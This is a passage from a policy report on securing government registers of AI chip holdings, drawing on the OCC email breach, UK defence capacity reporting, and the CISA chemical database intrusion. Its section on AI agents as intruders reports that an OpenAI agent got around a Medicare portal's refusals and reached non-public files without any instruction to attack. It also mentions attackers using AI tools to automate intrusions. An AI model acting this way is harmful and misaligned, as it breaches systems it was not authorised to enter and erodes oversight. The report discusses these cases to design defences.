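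That case is much like the earlier example of an official who learns from a chip report that a company has cancelled a $1.5 billion order. Other laws would still apply, including the Trade Secrets Act. A bank examiner who improperly reveals the names of a bank's borrowers can also go to prison for up to a year. But a compute-reporting law would be much safer if it made disclosing a report and trading on it offences in their own right.

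The OCC also wants to relax the secrecy rules for banks because it thinks the current rules overemphasize confidentiality. Under the proposal, a bank could share confidential supervisory information without prior approval in six situations, such as with a company negotiating to merge with it. Some recipients would have to sign confidentiality agreements. Orrick's *FDIC proposes expanded sharing of confidential information without prior approval* (2026) describes a similar plan that the FDIC approved in June. Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information* notes that material differences between the three agencies' rules would remain.

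Cloud companies would have the same problem under a total ban on disclosure, because the seller of a data centre could not tell a buyer whether inspectors had found missing chips there. A compute regulator could let the seller show the findings to a serious buyer under a written agreement, as the OCC proposes for mergers.

### Professional secrecy in the European Union

Article 53 of the EU's Capital Requirements Directive requires anyone who works or has worked for a bank supervisor to keep confidential information secret. They may disclose it only in summary or aggregate form, so that nobody can identify an individual bank. Exceptions include criminal cases, exchanges with other authorities and some lawsuits after a bank has failed.

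The directive does not define "confidential information". The EU's Court of Justice supplied a definition in *Baumeister* (2018), a case about a similar rule for investment firms. Ewald Baumeister had lost money in Phoenix, a German firm that ran a pyramid scheme, and asked the German financial supervisor, BaFin, for documents from its file. BaFin refused. The Court held that a supervisor's file is not automatically secret. Information in it is confidential if it meets two conditions:

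- It is not public.
- Its disclosure would probably harm the person who supplied it, a third party, or the proper functioning of supervision.

Officials must apply this test when someone requests the information, even if they classified it as confidential when they received it. The Court added that business secrets normally lose their protection after five years, unless the company shows that they are still essential to its commercial position or someone else's.

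This test is harder to meet than exemption 8, which protects a whole category of documents with no expiry date, although the OCC has proposed normally releasing records on request after 25 years. The five-year presumption would suit chip counts and purchase plans, which lose most of their commercial value within about a year, but not addresses, because a data centre that opened in 2026 will probably still be there in 2031. The Court exempted information that is confidential for reasons other than its commercial importance, such as supervisors' methods. Physical security might be another such reason. Lawmakers could specify that an unpublished address stays confidential for as long as the site operates, rather than leave the question to a court.

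### The breach at the OCC

On 11 February 2025, Microsoft's security staff warned the OCC about a service account, which software uses to run automatic tasks. In its letter to bank chief executives, the OCC (2025) explained that the account had administrator privileges and was interacting with staff mailboxes in unusual ways. The logins came through a commercial virtual private network, a service that hides a user's real location. The next day, the OCC confirmed that the activity was unauthorised and disabled the account.

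The intruder had used the account to get into staff mailboxes and their attachments. The letter does not explain how the intruder gained control of the account. Two security firms, Mandiant and CrowdStrike, found no sign that the intruder had moved from the email system into other OCC systems.

The best-known figures for the breach come from the press. Security Magazine's *Hackers accessed 150,000 emails from a government agency* cites Bloomberg's count of 103 compromised accounts. Claims Journal (2025) reports that the hackers had access to more than 150,000 emails from June 2023 onwards, while Fortune (2025) gives roughly 150,000 from May 2023. Either date means the intruder went unnoticed for about 20 months. The OCC's public notices and its letter to the banks confirm the discovery in February 2025 but give no start date or number of accounts or emails. Fortune also reported that it was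 unclear who was responsible.

Banks learned about the breach in stages:

| Date in 2025 | What the OCC did | What banks learned |
|---|---|---|
| 12 February | Confirmed the intrusion and disabled the account | Nothing publicly |
| 26 February | Published a short notice | A "limited number" of email accounts were affected, with no sign of any impact on the financial sector |
| 8 April | Notified Congress of a major incident | The emails included highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition |
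| 10 April | Gave trade associations a statement | Additional details |
| 14 April | Wrote to bank chief executives | How the intruder had reached the mailboxes, and that the OCC would tell each bank if the intruder had accessed information about it |

The February notice, reproduced in Mondo Visione's *US Office Of The Comptroller Of The Currency Reports Security Incident* (2025), was much too reassuring. The letter explaining the intrusion went out 61 days after the OCC confirmed it, while staff were still reading the stolen emails to find out what they contained. The OCC offered banks the email domains that appeared in the compromised messages so that each bank could look up what it had sent.

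The OCC already had more secure ways to receive documents. Many banks used its BankNet portal and Large File Transfer system, but sensitive information about banks had still ended up in staff mailboxes. A compute regulator with a secure portal could make the same mistake if its officials emailed one another a list of sites.

The secrecy laws did not help either, since a hacker who has already broken into a government system is unlikely to worry about a further penalty for disclosure. The OCC was at least partly responsible for the weaknesses. In the agency's announcement of the notice to Congress, its acting head, Rodney Hood, promised to remedy "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies" and to hold people accountable for any internal warnings that the agency had missed (OCC, 2025).

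### The banks' response

Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan, BNY Limit Information Sharing With OCC After Hack* (2025) reported on 15 April that JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon had stopped sending information to the OCC electronically. They worried about the security of their own networks as well as the stolen files. This was reasonable, because bank staff are likely to open a message from a regulator's real email account. Some files that banks hand over are also extremely sensitive. PYMNTS's *OCC Hack Prompts Information Sharing Limits From Big Banks* mentions National Security Letters, which are secret government demands for records, often in terrorism or espionage investigations.

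Other large banks reacted differently. Bursztynsky's *Major U.S. banks pause data sharing with this federal bureau* reports that Bank of America looked for more secure electronic channels. InvestmentNews' *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* reports that Citigroup did not limit its sharing. Citigroup was under closer supervision than its competitors because of an OCC consent order, so it may have felt less free to object, though one bank is not enough to prove that.

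A former OCC enforcement official, cited in GRC Report's *OCC Email Breach Prompts JPMorgan & BNY Mellon to Curb Data Sharing*, called the banks' response a fundamental challenge to the agency's authority to examine them. The agency lost a convenient way to receive files, but an OCC spokesperson quoted by InvestmentNews said that on-site examiners still had access to the bank information they needed.

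### The reforms of 2026

In July 2026, 17 months after the discovery, the three agencies adopted a common procedure for their most sensitive material. The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC's *Statement regarding Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach* (2026) gives four examples: network diagrams, detailed results of penetration tests (simulated attacks on a bank's systems), technical details of security weaknesses, and succession plans. The procedure works as follows:

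1. At the start of an examination, examiners tell the bank that it may identify information it considers highly sensitive.
2. The bank raises its concerns, and the examiners discuss with it whether the information qualifies.
3. If it does, they choose a safer method, such as reading the document at the bank, viewing it on the bank's own systems, or accepting a redacted copy or summary.
4. If they later decide that they need the document for their records, they can still ask for it, with approval from their superiors.

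A bank that disagrees can take the matter higher within the agency, but it cannot go to court, because the statement creates no enforceable rights. Mondaq's *Banking Agencies Coordinate Handling Of Highly Sensitive Examination Information* suggests that the OCC breach at least partly prompted the change, although the agencies named no particular event. It adds that a bank still can't simply refuse to provide information.

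The industry had wanted something similar. SIFMA's *Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators* (2026), a framework from a trade association for securities firms and banks, recommends screen-sharing, on-site review and company-hosted applications. SIFMA argues that every additional copy of a sensitive document increases the risk of exposure. BPI, which represents large banks, welcomed the agencies' statement because it lets banks keep highly sensitive data in their own systems.

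The agencies also made what ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies promise new approach for handling sensitive information* (2026) calls a new pledge, to notify affected banks of a breach within 72 hours. The 72 hours begin only when the agency has good reason to believe that a breach has occurred and has determined which banks it affects, so banks could still wait much longer than 72 hours after a breach is discovered. In 2025, the OCC was still working through the stolen emails two months after discovering the breach, so it might have kept the new promise without sending its letter any earlier.

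A compute regulator could avoid this by warning every company on its register within 72 hours of confirming an intrusion and sending details later. The delay matters more for chips than for most bank data, because information about chips in storage is useful to a thief for only a few days or weeks. A company that hears about the intrusion after 61 days has probably already installed the chips or had them stolen.

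The OCC has also hired a new chief information security officer and a new technology chief. Its current head, Jonathan Gould, told a House hearing that the agency was taking a "critical eye" to its public-facing portals, according to FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*.

Recent audits at two other agencies found problems that a better portal would not solve. FedScoop's *Fed employee repeatedly removed sensitive files, watchdog finds* describes a Federal Reserve employee who set off 279 data-loss alerts in the 90 days before retiring. At least 111 of the alerts potentially involved sensitive files about monetary policy. Managers did not follow up on the alerts properly, and the Federal Reserve never recovered all of the files.

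Auditors rated the security programme at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which also holds confidential supervisory records, at level 2 out of 5 and partly blamed staff cuts, according to FedScoop's *Understaffed CFPB's security program has foundational 'weaknesses,' OIG says*. The bureau's technology chief replied that the audit had overlooked significant improvements and that there had been no major security incident in the 2026 fiscal year. Still, a regulator that is well staffed when a company sends it a chip inventory may not be as well staffed five years later.

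### What would work for compute reports

On-site viewing is the easiest part of this system to adopt for the most sensitive details. An inspector can read floor plans, security arrangements and diagrams of the links between sites at the data centre and leave without a copy. These documents resemble the network diagrams in the agencies' statement. On-site viewing works less well for addresses and chip counts, because an official has to compare them across companies. If each company showed its list only on its own premises, nobody could easily see that two companies had reported the same 5,000 chips. A company could also change its list between visits, unless the regulator could detect changes without keeping a copy.

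Viewing documents on site also takes staff. The OCC could fall back on it in 2025 because it already had examiners inside large banks, but a new compute regulator would start with none. The number of staff it needed would depend on how many companies it covered. The US government estimated in 2024 that at most 15 companies exceeded its reporting thresholds, and a small team could visit all of them regularly. A register based on the 2026 export threshold of about 758 H100s would include many more sites, and inspectors could visit only some of them each year.

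Bank supervisors also have more power over the companies they supervise than a chip regulator would. A national bank needs a federal charter, and its supervisor can restrict its business if it refuses to cooperate. JPMorgan could stop sending files electronically for a while, but it could not opt out of supervision. In most countries, an AI company needs no comparable licence to own chips. If it stopped trusting the regulator, it could put its next cluster in a country without a reporting law, or divide its chips among subsidiaries that each fall below the reporting threshold. A breach could therefore do more lasting damage to a chip register than to bank supervision.

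Finally, information stolen from a bank regulator often goes out of date. A bank can correct the weaknesses an examiner describes, and its financial position changes over time. The owner of a secret data centre can strengthen the site's defences after a leak but cannot make its address secret again. A compute regulator should therefore be more reluctant than a bank regulator to collect sensitive details, particularly about small sites that outsiders have not yet found.

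## How defence procurement protects sensitive information

Defence ministries hold secrets about fixed sites, such as shipyards and missile factories, and their rules for handling documents are stricter than those of bank supervisors. Most of these rules protect government information held by companies, such as drawings that a navy sends to the firm making a submarine part. With compute reports, companies give their own information to the government. This weakens the comparison, because a government can cancel a careless firm's contract, but a company cannot lawfully stop reporting to a careless regulator.

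The closest precedent is the British law on single-source contracts, which the government awards without competition. The law requires large suppliers to tell the Ministry of Defence (MOD) where their sites are, what they can produce there and how much of that capacity they use.

### Classification and clearance

The United States classifies information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on whether a leak could cause damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage to national security. Britain's levels are OFFICIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET. Most routine government work is OFFICIAL, and officials mark the more sensitive part OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE.

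A person may read a Secret document only if they have a personnel clearance, which the government grants after a background check, and a need to know, meaning a task that requires that document. An engineer with a Secret clearance who works on radar may not read Secret submarine drawings.

The engineer's employer needs a facility clearance. Before granting one, US officials review the company for foreign ownership, control or influence, checking who owns its shares, who sits on its board, whom it owes money and where its revenue comes from. If a foreign owner could influence the classified work, the company may have to put that work under government-approved US citizens. A data-centre operator with a foreign parent can count its chips without a clearance, but it might need such an arrangement before receiving a classified letter about them.

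Security clearances also create sensitive files. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people. Applicants had to tell the government about their debts, relatives and foreign contacts to get a clearance. The clearance rules did not protect this information, which applicants had given to the government much as companies would give compute reports to a regulator.

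### Controlled unclassified information

Controlled unclassified information is unclassified US government information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires officials to protect. A chip register built from export reports would probably already qualify, because the Export Control Reform Act restricts its release.

Contractors that hold such information for the Defense Department must follow NIST SP 800-171, a standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The version the department uses has 110 requirements, such as logging who uses a system, encrypting files in transit and asking for a second proof of identity besides a password. For years, the department relied mainly on contractors' own word that they complied. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) adds checks, which the department is phasing into new contracts on a schedule it adopted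 in 2025:

| Phase | Start | Main new requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 November 2025 | Self-assessment |
| 2 | 10 November 2026 | A certificate from an independent assessor for many contracts that involve controlled unclassified information |
| 3 | 10 November 2027 | A government assessment against further requirements for the most sensitive programmes |
| 4 | 10 November 2028 | The appropriate level in all contracts that the programme covers |

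A contractor starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it fails. A contractor that scores at least 88 and has only minor gaps can get a conditional certificate, and then has 180 days to close the gaps.

The programme doesn't certify the government's own computers, and it covers only Defense Department contracts. If the Commerce Department hired a company to run a chip register, it would have to write an equivalent check into the contract.

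Stolen files can do serious damage even if they are unclassified. The Washington Post reported that Chinese government hackers took 614 gigabytes from a US Navy contractor in 2018, including plans for a supersonic anti-ship missile. The files were on an unclassified network, but officials told the newspaper that the material could count as classified when taken together. A complete chip register is likewise more sensitive than its individual entries.

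### One document from marking to destruction

Suppose the MOD gives a British engineering firm an OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE drawing of a radar's power supply. The ministry first tells the firm in writing what is sensitive, as it did for a contract in MOD's *TacSys Organisation Design* (2022), and attaches standard security conditions. One version of these conditions, sent to a supplier by Knight, a security lead for the ministry, covers material the supplier generates as well as material it receives. The firm's own notes on the drawing may therefore need the same protection.

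Inside the firm, only staff with a need to know may open the drawing. They encrypt it before sending it over the internet and lock up paper copies when nobody is using them.

The firm needs the ministry's approval before it passes OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE work to a subcontractor abroad (MOD, 2023). It doesn't need approval to use a subcontractor in Britain for work below SECRET, or for SECRET work if the subcontractor has a facility clearance. At the end of the job, the firm returns the drawing or destroys it so that nobody could reconstruct it.

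A compute regulator could adopt most of this procedure with the roles reversed. The company would mark the sensitive fields in its report, and the regulator would need the company's consent or a specific legal ground before sharing them with a contractor or a foreign government. The destruction requirement is harder to adopt because a regulator needs last year's chip count to check this year's, whereas the engineering firm has no further use for the drawing.

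### What a British capacity report contains

Britain's single-source rules have covered contracts worth £140.1 billion since 2015, according to the Single Source Regulations Office (SSRO), the public body that oversees them. If a group has a qualifying contract of at least £50 million, its ultimate parent company normally has to file a strategic industry capacity report every year. Making the parent responsible avoids the uncertainty about subsidiaries in the 2024 US proposal.

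*The Single Source Contract Regulations 2014* set out the contents, many of which resemble fields in a compute report:

| In the capacity report | Nearest equivalent for AI chips |
|---|---|
| Name and location of each site with at least £10 million of defence costs | Site address |
| Capacity of the site and how far the company used it | Number of chips installed, and their actual use |
| Key infrastructure on the site | Network and power supply |
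| Companies in the group that work there | Owner and operator |
| Expected contracts of at least £50 million, with dates | Planned clusters |
| Parties to supporting contracts of at least £25 million | Chip suppliers and landlords |
| Forecast costs and labour needs for five years | No close equivalent |

The report also covers spare capacity, shortages, planned investments and likely mergers. A foreign intelligence service could use it to find a factory that several weapons depend on.

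The site threshold was originally £1 million. *Amendments to the Single Source Contract Regulations 2014* raised it to £10 million in 2019, but SSRO's *User Guide for Strategic Industry Capacity Report* (2025) still gives the old figure. A supplier that relied on the guide would describe small sites it could have left out, and outsiders probably know least about those sites.

Suppliers file their statutory reports through DefCARS, the SSRO's online system, but SSRO's *Guidance on DefCARS functionality* (2025) makes an exception for the strategic industry capacity report. SSRO's *DefCARS supplier reports guidance* (2026) confirms that companies may still submit it on paper. The report has no template because, according to SSRO's *User guide for strategic industry capacity report*, the information is too specific to each company.

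Narrative reports kept on paper in a locked cabinet are out of hackers' reach, but an official can't easily search them for two companies that both claim the same building. It is also unclear how completely the reports stay out of the database, since an introductory SSRO briefing lists strategic capacity among the data that DefCARS holds.

The deadline is far too late for reporting AI chips. A supplier whose accounting year ends on 31 March 2026 has until 31 March 2027 to report, and can agree an extension to the end of September 2027. At the growth rate Epoch AI found, the capacity of the largest AI data centre would grow almost sixfold in the 18 months between the year end and the extended deadline.

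### Who may see the reports

Suppliers send capacity reports to the MOD and the SSRO. The SSRO's own contractors may also need access to confidential information, and the SSRO requires them to follow the same handling standards as its staff.

Schedule 5 of the *Defence Reform Act 2014* makes unauthorised disclosure a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, a fine, or both. The regulations list the main contents of a capacity report as protected information, so a prosecutor does not have to prove that a leaked site address was commercially valuable. This is clearer than the American survey rules, which left doubts about companies' quarterly notices.

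The protection lasts for 30 years but ends earlier if the business closes. Ending protection when a business closes would be a mistake in a law on compute reports. If a leasing company sold its 60,000 chips to another firm and then closed, its old report would lose protection even though the chips might still be in the same building.

The Act permits disclosure in a long list of cases, including:

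- with the consent of the business
- to help any government minister carry out official functions
- to a contractor that provides procurement services to the MOD
- for criminal or civil proceedings
- in answer to a freedom-of-information request
- in a form that identifies nobody

The exception for ministers is very broad. It could cover passing a site address to the energy department, and perhaps to a foreign government if the foreign secretary had a reason to share it. The freedom-of-information exception does not oblige officials to release anything, because freedom-of-information law has its own exemptions. The defence secretary can also remove this exception by an order that both Houses of Parliament approve.

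Like the US survey rules, the offence covers disclosing the data but not using it, and the MOD, which receives the data, is also the customer. The SSRO's briefing presents the data as helping the MOD negotiate contracts. An official who reads that a shipyard is half empty can push for a lower price, which the law is meant to allow. A government that rents computing power for its own departments would have the same advantage over a cloud company whose report showed thousands of idle chips. A compute-reporting law should therefore bar the government's buyers from seeing the reports.

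A criminal penalty does little to prevent carelessness. In February 2022, someone working for the MOD emailed a spreadsheet that he believed contained about 150 names of Afghans seeking resettlement. It actually contained the details of nearly 19,000 applicants, many of them in danger from the Taliban. The ministry found out in August 2023, after someone posted part of the list on Facebook. Those applicants, too, had given their information to the government and could not control what happened to it.

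### Gaps in the reporting duty

A British supplier may withhold information if reporting it would break a duty of confidentiality to someone outside its group. It must tell the defence secretary what it is withholding and why. If the defence secretary suspects the duty has no genuine commercial reason, the SSRO investigates. A compute register could not work with this exception, because most confidentiality agreements between data-centre operators and their clients presumably have a genuine commercial reason.

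The fines are also small. The maximum for a missing capacity report ranges from £20,000 to £500,000, depending on the total price of the group's qualifying contracts, with a 20 percent surcharge for repeated offences. The top figure would buy roughly 20 data-centre GPUs. As of May 2024, the regulations set fines for misleading reports only when those reports concerned individual contracts, so a supplier that invented its capacity figures did not risk a fine. A false chip count may be worse than a missing one because the regulator has no obvious reason to follow it up.

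### Reports that officials do not read

The SSRO noted in its *Review of the Single Source Regulatory Framework* (July 2026) that the MOD had used DefCARS to review 53 percent of supplier reports for 2024/25. This figure may be a poor guide to capacity reports, which companies can file outside the system, and officials may have read some reports elsewhere. But the SSRO believes that the MOD does not use some submissions at all, and says enforcement against suppliers that fail to file is inconsistent. For reports on individual contracts, it found that the MOD was verifying only around a quarter of the data, the lowest rate on record.

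The SSRO proposes that suppliers file capacity reports only when the defence secretary asks for them in writing. The change is mainly meant to save work, but it would also leave fewer sensitive documents in government files, where a report can leak even if no one reads it.

This would suit the more sensitive details about a data centre, such as its floor plan. It would not suit the basic inventory, because the MOD already knows who its suppliers are, whereas one purpose of a chip register is to reveal clusters the government does not know about.

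Ministers have concentrated on other parts of the system. They laid the year's first amendments before Parliament on 14 May (UK Parliament, *Single Source Contract (Amendment) Regulations 2026*, 2026). The defence minister Luke Pollard said that day that these would raise the extra profit available for good performance from 2 to 10 percentage points (Pollard, 2026). He also announced a second set that would raise the minimum value of a qualifying contract from £5 million to £25 million. Capacity reports already depend on a £50 million threshold, so the second change would hardly affect who files them.

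The SSRO calculated that a £25 million minimum would have excluded 58 percent of active contracts but only about 2.4 percent of their total value. In *Defence firms incentivised to deliver on time*, MOD likewise expects to keep 97 percent of the value within the system. A similar minimum for a chip register might also exclude little of the country's total computing power, but it would remove many of the small sites where an export inspector most needs help.

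### Should compute reports be classified?

The US government could probably classify a chip register. Executive Order 13526 of 2009 allows officials to classify information under government control if its release could cause damage and it concerns, for example, the vulnerabilities of infrastructure relating to national security. They can also classify a compilation of unclassified facts if it reveals something harmful that the separate facts do not. A reporting company's own records would stay unclassified.

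Classification would move the register to separate, better-guarded networks and restrict it to people with clearances. In the United States, it could also strengthen the threat of punishment for leaks. An official who leaks a trade secret faces up to a year in prison, while the Espionage Act allows up to ten years for unlawfully disclosing national defence information. A Secret marking makes an Espionage Act case much easier to prove, although the Act does not formally require the information to be classified.

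The benefit is smaller in Britain. The Official Secrets Act 1989 covers Crown servants and government contractors, according to the barristers' chambers 2 Hare Court (2019). A legal document in the online library CYRILLA gives the Act's maximum prison sentence as two years, the same as for leaking a capacity report. Parliament can therefore punish leaks severely without classifying anything. But Butler, in *Official Secrecy and the Criminalisation of Unauthorised Disclosures*, argues that the growing number of separate disclosure offences has undermined the 1989 Act, which was meant to narrow the criminal law on leaks. The single-source offence also has no general exception for exposing wrongdoing. If a compute law copied that offence, an official who told a newspaper that the regulator was ignoring missing chips could go to prison.

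Classification would make the regulator's everyday work harder. Suppose two companies report the same 5,000 chips, and an analyst wants to ask one company's inventory manager about the duplication. If the finding is Secret and the manager is a Canadian without a US clearance, the analyst cannot explain the problem. US clearances are normally open only to citizens, and AI companies employ many foreigners. The regulator would also have difficulty hiring chip specialists, who might wait months for a clearance. It would have similar trouble warning an electricity regulator about a site that several hospitals' data depended on. Sharing an entry with Malaysia would require a decision to release classified information to a foreign government, even if Malaysian officials had supplied half of it.

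Secrecy can also reduce what companies report. The British regulations exclude a subcontract from the single-source regime if reporting on it would require disclosures that the defence secretary considers a risk to national security. The regulator's data may therefore omit the most secret work.

Ordinary compute reports should probably stay unclassified but be protected by a legal ban on disclosure and misuse, and by security at least as strict as the rules for controlled unclassified information require. Officials could classify what they add themselves, such as a list of suspected hidden sites or an assessment of which buildings an attacker would need to hit together. An intruder who stole all the unclassified reports could still repeat much of that assessment, so this arrangement would work only if the regulator also stored the reports in a way that kept one break-in from exposing them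 all.

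## Receiving, storing and using reports securely

Hackers have already broken into a government system much like a chip register. The US Chemical Security Assessment Tool held compulsory reports from companies that stored dangerous chemicals, including details of where they kept the chemicals and how they guarded them. The tool belonged to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which advises the rest of the US government on computer security. An intruder had access from 23 to 26 January 2024.

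### The chemical database

CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification* lists what the intruder might have seen:

- surveys with each site's name and address, and the amount and storage of its chemicals
- assessments of each high-risk site's weaknesses, including the location of its security features
- security plans, including the types of fences, locks and alarms
- personal details of people whom companies had submitted for terrorism checks
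- names and business contact details of the system's users

The intruder broke into a device that handled remote connections and returned to it several times over two days. CISA had encrypted all the information with AES-256, a standard cipher with a 256-bit key. It found no evidence that the intruder had copied any data or got beyond the device.

In April 2024 the Department of Homeland Security notified Congress that CISA "cannot disprove access or exfiltration with a high degree of confidence", because investigators could see too little of what had happened inside the old system. Investigators also found copies of the encryption keys in the same environment as the data, although CISA said the intruder could not have seen them. Senator Grassley (2025) published the notice with a letter complaining that CISA had not fully answered his questions.

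On 19 January, four days before the intrusion, CISA ordered federal agencies to deal with flaws in the same brand of remote-access device, and it says it quickly followed its own order. It still learned of the break-in from an outside researcher and a supplier.

The department took until 25 March to decide that this was a major incident, and notified Congress four days later. Officials had acknowledged the compromise to reporters by then, according to TechTarget's *CISA discloses breach of Chemical Security Assessment Tool*. CISA's official letter to companies (CISA, 2024) arrived on 20 June, 146 days after the discovery. The system held personal data submitted for terrorism checks on 506,191 people. CISA had never collected their contact details, so it asked the companies to notify them, voluntarily and without compensation.

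### AI agents as intruders

More recently, on 19 June 2026, an AI agent from OpenAI gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, while researching medical spending. An AI agent is software in which an AI model carries out a task over many steps, for example by searching websites. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes the incident as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

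The damage was small. The portal was an old system for aggregate statistics, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. But the government learned of the intrusion only when OpenAI reported it 83 days later. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary inquiry that it "might not have been discovered" otherwise.

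The agent was looking for an answer, and nobody had told it to attack anything. When the portal refused some of its requests, it found a way around the refusal. An OpenAI spokeswoman quoted in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites* said the company's models often turn to government websites as authoritative sources. A chip register would be the authoritative source on a question many people might ask an AI system. The regulator should therefore keep the register well separated from the servers that publish its statistics, so that an agent looking for a national total does not come across the confidential files.

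The confirmed US cases involving OpenAI's agents were milder. ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026) reports that they retrieved only public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. The research lab Transluce found that an agent apparently from OpenAI tried and failed to hack an Education Department website. Transluce also found unexpected agent activity aimed at other agencies, including the Commerce Department, which receives the US chip reports. Transluce could not clearly attribute all of this activity to OpenAI.

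Criminals and spies deliberately use AI agents. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that by November CISA had responded to "numerous" incidents involving tools that automate parts of an intrusion. CISA confirmed that the targets included federal agencies but would not say how many.

US officials suspect hackers tied to China of using one such tool against several agencies, including networks used by the CIA and FBI, according to Khaleej Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). China denies it. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* notes that the FBI's public warning about the tool did not link it to those breaches.

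The speed of these attacks matters more to a chip regulator than who was behind them. Greig cites Canadian officials who handled cases in which attackers gained privileged access to cloud systems less than three hours after choosing a target. An official who checked the access records every morning might discover a theft only after it was over. The system should instead automatically block an account that behaves strangely, for example by opening 50 site entries in ten minutes. These automatic blocks will sometimes lock out an analyst with an urgent deadline, so another official must be available to restore access.

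### A report from collection to deletion

The invented cloud company from the earlier example has 60,000 H100s installed at each of its two sites and 2,000 in storage. It files its report on 15 April.

First, the regulator should not collect details it does not need. Someone who stole the chemical reports could have learned where a site was and which locks and alarms protected it. The regulator should have to justify each field by naming a task that requires it. The cloud company's address and chip count would pass this test, but its alarm plan would not, because an inspector can read that on site.

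Before the report leaves the company, staff encrypt it with the regulator's public key. Only the matching private key can decrypt it. The regulator keeps the private key in a separate tamper-resistant device that decrypts individual entries on request and never releases the key. An intruder who copied the stored files would not get the key with them.

Encryption may be broken while the information it protects is still sensitive. According to Khaleej Times, the US National Security Agency warned in December 2026 that unspecified discoveries by AI companies pose a "significant threat" to encryption, though the risk was not yet immediate and widespread. A thief could copy an encrypted address now and read it years later, when the data centre will probably still be there. The regulator therefore needs to be able to replace its ciphers, and it should treat the theft of encrypted files as a breach.

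The company submits the report through a web portal. The portal is exposed to the internet, like the device that the intruder entered in 2024, so the regulator should expect attacks on it. If the portal never holds the private key, someone who breaks into it cannot read the reports. The portal should pass each report to an internal system within minutes and delete its own copy.

The cloud company and the regulator each need to verify the other's identity. An impostor could file a false report in the company's name, or pose as an official and ask for the real one. In *CISA Issues Notification of Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Cybersecurity Intrusion*, WaterISAC warned water utilities that phone scammers were impersonating CISA staff and told the utilities to check by calling the agency. The company should sign its report with a digital key registered in person, and the regulator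 should sign its receipts and questions. If someone phones to ask about the 2,000 stored chips, staff should hang up and call the regulator on a number they already have.

The regulator can lose a stored report as well as leak it. It needs a backup of the register in case an attacker or a technical fault destroys the original. The backup needs the same encryption as the register, with its keys stored separately.

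Analysts can easily make more copies of the register, for example by exporting it to a spreadsheet or pasting part of it into an AI tool. According to the AI Incident Database, a March 2025 incident involved ChatGPT and data on applicants to a New South Wales housing programme. The state agency disclosed it in October. A chip regulator can have its analysts work inside a closed system that lets them export results but not whole records. CISA advises against giving AI agents broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data. A written instruction is not enough to limit an agent, since the Medicare agent did not stop when it was refused. Any agent the regulator uses in the closed system should have an account that can open only the fields its task requires.

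Suppose a cloud company discovers in May that its April report listed stored chips as installed. The system should add the correction as a new signed version, record the reason for the change, and keep the old version. If companies could overwrite earlier figures, a dishonest one could hide missing chips as soon as an inspector asked about them. The company should also be able to view its own entry, since an official may have mistyped a site number.

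The regulator should not keep reports longer than necessary. The chemical database held submissions from as far back as June 2007. Congress had let the programme's legal authority lapse in July 2023, so the intruder reached reports that the government could no longer require. A chip register could set a separate expiry date for each field. The regulator might delete a purchase plan once the chips arrive, keep chip counts for three years to check later counts against them, and keep an address until the site closes. US agencies generally need an approved schedule before they can destroy records, so the regulator should arrange one before it receives the first report. A law that ends the reporting duty should also require officials to delete old reports.

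Deleting a report from the main database leaves copies in the backups. One solution is to encrypt each report with its own key and destroy that key when the report expires, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable. This fails if someone has kept a copy of the key, as happened in the chemical system, or has exported the report in readable form.

The last step is to warn the company if there is a breach, and outsiders must also be able to warn the regulator. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that OpenAI sent an email early on a Thursday in September 2026 to an address for security tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, first saw it on Friday afternoon, began checking it on Monday and took the portal offline on Tuesday evening. The prime minister's office heard about it after nine days. IDM's *Services Australia Privacy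 Controls Need Work* cites a national audit that found the agency had processed only 27 percent of confirmed data breaches on time between July 2019 and June 2025.

OpenAI was also slow to give notice. It had documented the intrusion by 12 August but waited almost another month. Kwon told the inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and had learned that it was better to notify people with partial information. A chip regulator should also notify companies before its investigation is over, so that they can move their stored chips in time. The regulator and the company each need a contact who answers at weekends, and they should test the arrangement regularly.

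### Officials with access

To limit misuse by its own officials, the regulator can let each of them see only the fields of a report that their work requires. Someone who plans electricity supply needs to know a site's power consumption but not who its tenants are. A second official should have to approve any search that returns more than, say, 20 identified sites.

The system should also record who opened which entry, when and for what task. Such logs can fail without anyone noticing. In November 2025, OpenAI set a variable incorrectly when it reorganised one of its services, which stopped some customers' audit logs. A separate fault had disrupted the monitoring, and the company found out only when customers complained in February 2026. A regulator could open a dummy entry every day and check that it appears in the log. Someone also has to act on the alerts. Managers at the Federal Reserve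 failed to do this properly.

The logs are sensitive too. In November 2026, news broke of a breach of an unclassified system that US intelligence analysts use to study public information. IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Linked to AI Tool the FBI Warned About* cites security experts who warned that the analysts' searches could reveal what interested the agencies and what they had overlooked. If an inspector opened the entry for one warehouse in Johor five times in a week, a smuggler who obtained the log would know to empty it. The regulator should keep the logs on a separate system, run by people who cannot open the reports or alter the logs.

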